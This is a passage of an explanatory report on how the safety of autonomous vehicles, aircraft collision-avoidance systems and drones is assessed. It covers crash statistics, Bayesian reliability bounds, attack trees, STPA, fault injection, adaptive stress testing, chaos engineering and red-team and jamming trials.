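This is strong evidence about injuries, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo staff, puts the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was killed by another car, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Even if that were the only death in Waymo's miles, counted regardless of fault, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's rate would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

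An outside study supports the broader result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than for human drivers. The reduction was 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, adds that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven ones, which is evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars achieve their safety by making driving more dangerous for the traffic behind them.

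The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the study. It excluded motorways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, and robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether passengers are aboard, show a similar reduction. The lack of motorway data is harder to dismiss, since Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. No other American operator publishes its driverless mileage, so these results apply only to Waymo.

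The evidence also came after deployment and pools many software versions, so it cannot establish the next version's safety before anyone rides in it.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Bayesian inference combines test results with prior knowledge, such as how a system was built. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, so engineers have to state more than they know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a conservative version that needs only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that a car meets its design goal. Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

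Let θ be the prior confidence that the death rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let *p* be the rate that engineers want to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose *p* is RAND's human rate and the design goal is 100 times safer. The method then requires these distances for 95 per cent confidence:

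| Prior confidence in the design goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

Good prior evidence cuts the required test distance to a quarter of RAND's figure, but a single death cancels this reduction. The last column uses an example from Zhao and colleagues in which events such as a burst tyre prevent any car from doing better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The least favourable belief is then that the car is either that good or no better than a human driver. A death would be very unlikely if the car were that good, so it is strong evidence that the car is no better than a human driver.

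The weak point is the 90 per cent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but learned driving software has no such history yet. The formula also treats every mile as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find that, if prior confidence is too low, even favourable results eventually reduce confidence in the system.

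Poor records can undermine the method too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows or overrides a car's planned action. If the log records that the monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, an analysis meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic. Labelling the errors is also difficult, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation.

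### Proof and simulation

Mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, so engineers don't have to wait for rare failures to appear in testing. It is feasible mainly for small components, such as the part of a car that brings it to a safe stop. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. A proof can support the prior confidence used in Zhao and colleagues' method. But it shows only that a component meets its specification, and Ariane 5's inertial units were following theirs when they shut down in flight.

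Developers can test vehicles over far more miles in simulation than on real roads. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with 20 million on real roads. The simulated total exceeds RAND's 8.8 billion, but the resulting failure rate applies to real roads only if the simulation contains the right hazards, in realistic proportions, and reproduces how sensors and people behave.

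Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because human crash records don't contain them.

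### Why failure rates do not apply to attacks

All of these estimates describe a machine in its usual surroundings. If *w(x)* is how often the machine meets input *x*, and *f(x)* is 1 when that input makes it fail and 0 otherwise, its failure rate is the sum

p = Σ w(x)f(x).

Testing and driving estimate this sum for ordinary values of *w*, but an attacker changes *w*. If one input in a million makes the machine fail, its ordinary failure rate is 0.000001. An attacker who sends only that input makes the same software fail every time.

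An attacker may not need long to find an input that causes a rare failure. With a copy of the software and 1,000 random trials a second, an attacker can run a million trials in about 17 minutes, and one who can read the code may need far fewer. NASA's guideline classes failure modes with a probability of 0.1 per cent or less as "non-credible". This makes sense for natural faults in a spacecraft, but it would exclude many of the failures an attacker looks for.

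A clean record is also weak evidence about attacks if nobody has attempted one. The number of attempts depends on what attackers want and what their tools cost, and both can change suddenly. Engineers can estimate how often a machine will meet ordinary faults, but they need a different kind of claim for attacks.

### Stated attackers and attack trees

One option is to state what the attacker can do and show that the machine survives it. For example, engineers can prove that the drone with five sensors tolerates two false ones. They don't need to estimate any probability for this, but they still have to justify assuming that an attacker won't control a third sensor.

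Attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, help with that choice. An attack tree has the same form as a fault tree, with an attacker's goal at the top, but engineers can put costs on the branches instead of probabilities. They add the costs together when the attacker needs several steps, and use the lowest cost when any one of several routes would do.

In the braking example, suppose an attacker can shut down the power supply through the car's diagnostic link for €50,000, or take over a brake channel for €100,000. If the two channels run different software, taking over both costs €200,000. If they run the same software, taking over the second costs almost nothing extra. Either way, the cheapest attack is on the power supply.

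If engineers secure the diagnostic link so well that attacking through it costs €500,000, the attacker will turn to the channels. The cheapest attack then costs €200,000 if the channels run different software, but only €100,000 if they run identical software. Making the link ten times as expensive to attack has therefore made the car only two to four times as expensive to attack.

Such costs are rough guesses and cover only the attacks that someone has imagined. One method in the car-security standard ISO/SAE 21434 instead rates how difficult an attack is, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Those ratings also go out of date, because AI models have made it much cheaper to find software flaws. An attack that once needed a team of specialists may soon need only one person.

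### Unsafe commands from working parts

Failure mode analysis, fault trees and many attack trees start from a part that breaks or that an attacker takes over. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control the machine. Nancy Leveson developed it because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

Analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control loops, showing who or what sends each command and what information comes back. For every command, they look for four kinds of danger: the controller doesn't give it when needed, gives it when it is harmful, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they work out how each could happen.

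For the command "brake", the analysis would include braking too late for an obstacle and braking hard in front of a lorry for no reason. For "pull over", it could include pulling over with a person under the car. In the Cruise accident, the brakes, steering and motor all worked, but the software told the car to pull over because it had misclassified the collision. A list of possible part failures would probably have missed this. An STPA team would have had to consider when pulling over is harmful, though they might not have thought of this particular case.

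In the last step of the security extension, STPA-Sec, analysts also consider how an attacker could forge a command, block it, or falsify the information that leads a controller to give it. They do not need to estimate how likely these attacks are. However, the method does not rank the dangerous scenarios it produces, and it gives analysts no way to know when the list is complete.

### Safety cases

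No single method is enough, so developers increasingly combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it prepares one before releasing a new configuration and treats its crash statistics as a later check on the process. In the braking example, the top claim might be that the car can always stop within a stated distance. Claims about the channels, the power supply, the monitor and the assumed attacker would support it, each with its own tests or proofs.

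The American standard UL 4600 provides a structure for examining such evidence for autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad also describe Assurance 2.0, in which engineers record "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false. For example, a shared power supply would be a defeater for the claim that two channels fail independently. A newly published flaw in software that both channels use would be another, and engineers would then have to reopen the case even if the car had never failed.

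Developers usually write the safety cases for their own products, and they can end up collecting support for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. A useful safety case therefore needs claims specific enough to test, such as "nobody can disable both brake channels by radio", and an outsider with the skill and permission to try to disprove them.

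## Testing by causing faults and by attacking

To check a claim that either of a car's two brake channels can stop the car, an engineer can switch one off and watch what happens. Engineers call this fault injection, and it lets them study in an afternoon a failure that might take years to occur on its own. Testing against an opponent differs in that people must look for ways to make the machine fail.

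### A campaign from start to finish

A fault-injection campaign begins with a fault model, the list of faults the engineers will cause. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) describe DriveFI, a tool they used to inject faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Their fault model had two levels. At the lower level, they flipped one or two bits in a result on the graphics processor, as radiation might. At the higher level, they overwrote data passed between parts of the software, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects.

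The engineers then choose where and when to inject each fault. In each simulated drive with Baidu's software, they could inject a fault at any of 2,400 camera frames. The higher-level list had 41 types of fault, so there were 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible single faults per drive.

Before injecting faults, engineers run the same drive without them to get a "golden run" for comparison. Jha and colleagues made 50 golden runs of each drive, none of which produced a hazard. They then injected faults and counted a hazard whenever the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

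Engineers also record whether the car detected each error and whether it recovered before the time to criticality ran out, because counting hazards does not show whether the car's protections worked. Suppose they inject 1,000 faults, of which 700 have no effect and 300 cause an error. The car detects 270 of these errors and recovers in time from 255. Of the 45 it does not handle in time, 10 end in a collision, and luck prevents one in the other 35. The car avoids harm in 99 per cent of the runs but handles only 85 per cent of the errors in time.

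### From simulation to the real machine

Most test campaigns start in simulation, where a crash does no damage and engineers can replay the same second of driving with and without the fault. But a simulator can pause while the driving software calculates, so engineers may not notice when an answer would have come too late on the road. They can avoid this by connecting the real driving computer to a simulated world, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing.

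Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, use such a set-up. A workstation simulates the traffic and sends camera images, ten per second, to the kind of small Nvidia computer that a vehicle might carry. That computer sends back driving commands 100 times a second. The experimenters can delay images, shift a camera out of alignment, or flip bits in the computer's processors. If an image arrives too late, the software treats it as missing. They measured how often the car completed each manoeuvre as it lost more images:

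| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

A single average would hide the most useful result, which is how long the car can keep using each function after a fault. A car with a faulty camera link could reasonably keep following other traffic for a while, but it should stop overtaking almost at once. Designers can use such measurements to decide which functions the car should give up first.

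Tests on the real machine come last and cover far fewer cases. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In two major flight tests, they flew only 279 scripted encounters, all arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart. They used the results to correct their simulations and find performance problems, not to demonstrate that the system was safe enough. Pilots then flew with a version of ACAS X across the United States for nine months, which led to further changes in its alerts and tracking of other aircraft.

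Live trials also involve people and equipment that may be missing from the simulation. On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats in California. According to a Navy statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a drone boat under tow received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. The drone boat overtook and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

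Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked the drone's autonomous mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres away from every other object. That rule may have been sensible at sea, but the drone was on a tow rope, so no manoeuvre could satisfy it. Flipping bits at random would have been a poor way to discover this problem. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats show clearly which mode they were in.

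A month later, one drone boat stalled during another test off California, and a second hit it and vaulted over its deck. Jeans, who reported the collision for Reuters, quotes a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error. Videos confirm that it happened, but the Navy declined to comment, so the cause of the collision is less certain than that of the June accident.

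### Why random injection finds so little

Jha and colleagues first injected faults at random, and the faults caused no hazards in about 5,000 runs over several weeks. Of the bit flips in the graphics processor, 1.9 per cent changed the car's commands without warning, but the car recovered every time. Another 7.35 per cent crashed or froze the software, failures that are easy to detect and that a backup computer could handle.

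Driving software recovers from most brief errors because it keeps recalculating. Fresh sensor data soon replaces a wrong value, filters smooth out sudden jumps, and a second sensor often detects what the first one missed. A wrong command is usually harmless if the car has room to correct it. In one simulated drive, the car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cut in and reduced the car's safety margin from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash. If the same change had happened a few seconds earlier, the car would probably have had time to brake.

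DriveFI looks for such moments by calculating the margin

δ = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop.

It steps through a golden run and predicts, for each moment and each type of fault, what δ would be just after the fault. To do this quickly, it uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the software's variables affect each other, which Jha and colleagues had trained on earlier runs. If δ is positive without the fault and predicted to be zero or negative with it, it adds the fault to a list for full simulation.

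In three drives with Baidu's software, this search picked out 561 faults in under four hours. Simulating them took about another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82 per cent) caused a hazard. Simulating every possible fault in the three drives would have taken about five years at nine minutes per run.

The comparison with random injection slightly overstates the advantage of the guided search, because part of its success came from using harsher faults. There were 295,200 possible faults across the three drives, and at least one in 640 was harmful, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have found about eight. But many of the random tests flipped bits in the processor, which is a much milder fault than forcing the throttle to its maximum. The guided search was still far more efficient, though nobody ran all the possible faults, so the number of harmful ones it missed is unknown.

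The harmful faults were also concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments, such as when the car first detected a pedestrian or took a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. One of the three drives had no such moments because nothing else was in the car's lane. Testing on that drive alone would have found no harmful faults.

### Choosing the bits as well as the moment

Later tools search inside the neural networks that interpret the road. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* tests OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by flipping two bits in its network's stored weights, the numbers learned in training. Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. A modern driver-assistance system has more than 53 billion possible double flips, too many for random testing to be practical.

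The search first ranks the weights by

importance = (gradient × weight)²,

where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the error in the car's predicted path. Among the 100 most important weights, it tries flipping individual bits and keeps the flip that pushes the path furthest towards a chosen danger, such as speeding up. It then repeats this for the second bit. A separate rule waits for a dangerous moment, such as a short gap to the vehicle ahead.

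| Bits | Moment | Runs with an unsafe gap to the vehicle ahead | Runs in which the car left its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Random | Chosen | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% |

Choosing the moment did not help with random bits, which did almost no damage at any time. With well-chosen bits, it raised the share of hazards and cut the average time before a hazard appeared from 6.5 seconds to 3.6. Timing probably helps more than the table shows, because even the "random" moments came from a 20-second stretch in which the car was moving fast and the gap was shrinking.

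The 42.25 per cent figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve with a copy of the network and a way to alter the car's memory. It is not an estimate of how often accidental flips endanger a car, because cosmic rays flip bits at random.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) falsifies what the car perceives instead of altering a network, regardless of which component might be at fault. To reduce the work of writing tests, Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to turn an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault into a test program. For one of their two driving systems, about 89 per cent of its programs compiled and ran properly, compared with 55 per cent from a model without this training on its first attempt. They estimate that their model cuts preparation time by a factor of 72.

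In most cases, success rates in the generated tests were within four percentage points of those in tests that engineers had prepared by hand. The exception was the hardest case, overtaking with 10 per cent of images lost, in which the car succeeded 62 per cent of the time in the generated tests and 55 per cent in the hand-made ones. A manufacturer that relied on the generated tests would have overestimated the car's performance in the case it handled worst.

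### The likeliest path to a collision

Searching only for harm can turn up very unlikely accidents. For example, almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment, and knowing this does little to improve the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

They tested prototypes of ACAS X in simulated encounters. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instructions from the system, and a model based on radar data supplied the probability of each manoeuvre. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search gives each simulated encounter a score, which in simplified form is

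score = Σ log p(xₜ) + R if the aircraft nearly collide, or
score = Σ log p(xₜ) − d if they do not,

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the manoeuvres at step *t*, R is a fixed reward and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance tells the search whether it is getting warmer. The logarithms make it prefer ordinary behaviour. If one near collision needs three manoeuvres that each have a probability of 1 in 10, their logarithms add up to −6.9. Another that needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2, so the search prefers the first.

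A learning algorithm tries many sequences and spends more time on the promising ones. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. When Lee and colleagues gave plain random sampling the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, it found none.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some encounters between three aircraft, the system told all three to climb at the same rate. The system coordinates climbs and descents between pairs of aircraft, and in rare cases every aircraft receives conflicting messages. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

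Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to find encounters that led to a near collision with only one of the two systems. They found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Alerting early enough to fix all of these rare cases would bring the unnecessary alerts back.

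The search picked the pilots' worst plausible behaviour in encounters that were already risky, so the 18 per cent is not a collision rate. To estimate a rate, engineers can use importance sampling, making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. If the simulated pilots make a rare manoeuvre 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting near collision counts as a thousandth of one. Where the search found no near collision, it may have missed one.

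### Breaking a live service on purpose

Some online companies deliberately cause failures in their services while customers are using them, which is called chaos engineering. Around 2010 the streaming company Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Netflix later practised losing a whole region of data centres by moving all of that region's traffic elsewhere. When Amazon's cloud service had a serious outage in one region in September 2015, Netflix recovered quickly, and its engineers credited these exercises.

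In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that start each second. They predict that it will hold steady, then cause a failure for a small share of users and stop the experiment if the prediction is wrong. This also tests things that simulations rarely include, such as whether the alarm reaches someone who knows what to do.

A robotaxi company can't copy this directly, because a car that stops in fast traffic may get someone killed. But the blackout in San Francisco and the outage in Wuhan were fleet-wide failures that no test of a single car would have revealed, and a company could rehearse them in parts.

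The staff are the easiest part to test. In the earlier example, 70 remote assistants could answer 140 questions a minute, while 3,000 cars normally sent 50. The company could add up to 90 simulated questions a minute to test the assistants at their limit without stopping any cars, as long as real questions always went first. It could also send half the assistants home and see how soon the queue starts to grow.

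Losing the data link is harder to test because the cars can block one another. Ten cars on a closed track form 45 pairs that might do so, while 100 cars form 4,950. A small trial can show whether each car leaves the lane when its link drops, but the company needs a simulation of the whole fleet to find the traffic jams. The same simulation could give every car an outdated map, or one on which all the traffic lights in a district are dark. The useful measures would be the longest time any car blocks a lane, the time until all the cars are out of the way, and how long an emergency dispatcher waits to reach a person.

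The US Navy had an unplanned test of this kind in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says that boats running Anduril's software rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is reasonable for one boat with a support vessel nearby, but boats that idle at the same time have to share the available tow boats, much as Waymo's cars share remote assistants.

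### Red teams and jammers

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. The team and the machine's owner agree on a goal, such as making a car brake by radio. They also agree on what the team may touch, how much it may know about the design, how long it has and who can stop the exercise. The team reports whether it succeeded, the route it took and the effort it needed, which gives engineers real effort figures for an attack tree.

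Outsiders sometimes do this testing without being asked. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep through its mobile data connection and disabled its transmission on a motorway while a journalist, who had agreed to take part, was driving. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because of the flaw, which ordinary driving would not have exposed.

Tests of satellite navigation need open space and official permission, because jamming can also affect aircraft and phones nearby. In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands, a military test range in New Mexico. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it dived, and a safety pilot had to save it. Norwegian authorities now hold a yearly event on the island of Andøya, where they jam and spoof satellite signals so companies can test their equipment.

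In a jamming trial, engineers raise the interference in steps and note the level at which the machine can no longer determine its position. Suppose a drone can just withstand a 10-watt jammer at a distance of 1 kilometre. The strength of a radio signal in the open falls with the square of the distance, so a similar 100-watt jammer would have the same effect at about 3.2 kilometres (√10). The measured level is more useful than a pass result because an army can use it to work out the effect of a stronger jammer.

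Flying without GPS is an easier test than flying under attack. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reports a US Navy announcement that a drone had flown missions and landed on ships without GPS or a pilot. This is good evidence that the drone can cope with a missing signal, but it does not show that the drone would reject a false one or recognise the ship if someone tried to fool its camera.

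Combat is a harsher test than any of these. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an incident record with AI-generated summaries, lists press reports that Ukrainian forces stopped using some Anduril drones because they crashed often and were vulnerable to jamming. Anduril responded that failures are part of development. That is a fair point about tests, which are meant to produce failures, but it is less convincing for equipment that soldiers already depend on.

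### What the next attacker changes

If a machine handles *n* randomly chosen faults without harm, the 3/n bound applies to its failure rate, provided the faults occur in the same proportions in the test as in service. A guided search deliberately breaks that condition, so a pass means only that the search found nothing. A pass is still encouraging if the same search has found faults in similar machines.

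A passed attack test supports even less, because attackers respond to what they find. They can study the defence that stopped the red team and try something else, whereas a worn-out chip cannot. They also have more time. Suppose a machine has one serious flaw, which takes a skilled person 100 days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. Five testers who work for ten days put in 50 person-days, and the chance that they miss the flaw is

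e^(−50/100) ≈ 61 per cent.

The machine would probably pass. If attackers around the world later spend 1,000 person-days on it, their chance of missing the flaw is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, 100 person-days give the same chance.

One successful attack proves that a machine has a flaw. Engineers therefore learn most from a red team that has the design documents and source code, since it is more likely to succeed. They have to repeat the test after each major change to the machine and whenever attackers get better tools.

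| Setting | What testers inject | What they measure | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and slow, such as a probe's cruise | Broken parts, flipped bits and lost commands, usually on a copy on the ground | Whether power, temperature and radio contact hold, and whether the machine accepts a repair | It can survive the listed faults until help arrives |
| Time-critical, such as motorway driving | Faults and late data at the worst moments; loss of links, maps or staff across a fleet | Time to recover, distance from a collision, how long lanes stay blocked | A limit on the failure rate if the faults match those in service; after a guided search, only that it found no harm |
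| Adversarial, such as flying under jamming | Jamming, false signals and forged commands, chosen by people who know the design | The effort or transmitter power an attack needs, time to detect it and recover, harm | This version resisted these attackers, with their knowledge, equipment and time |
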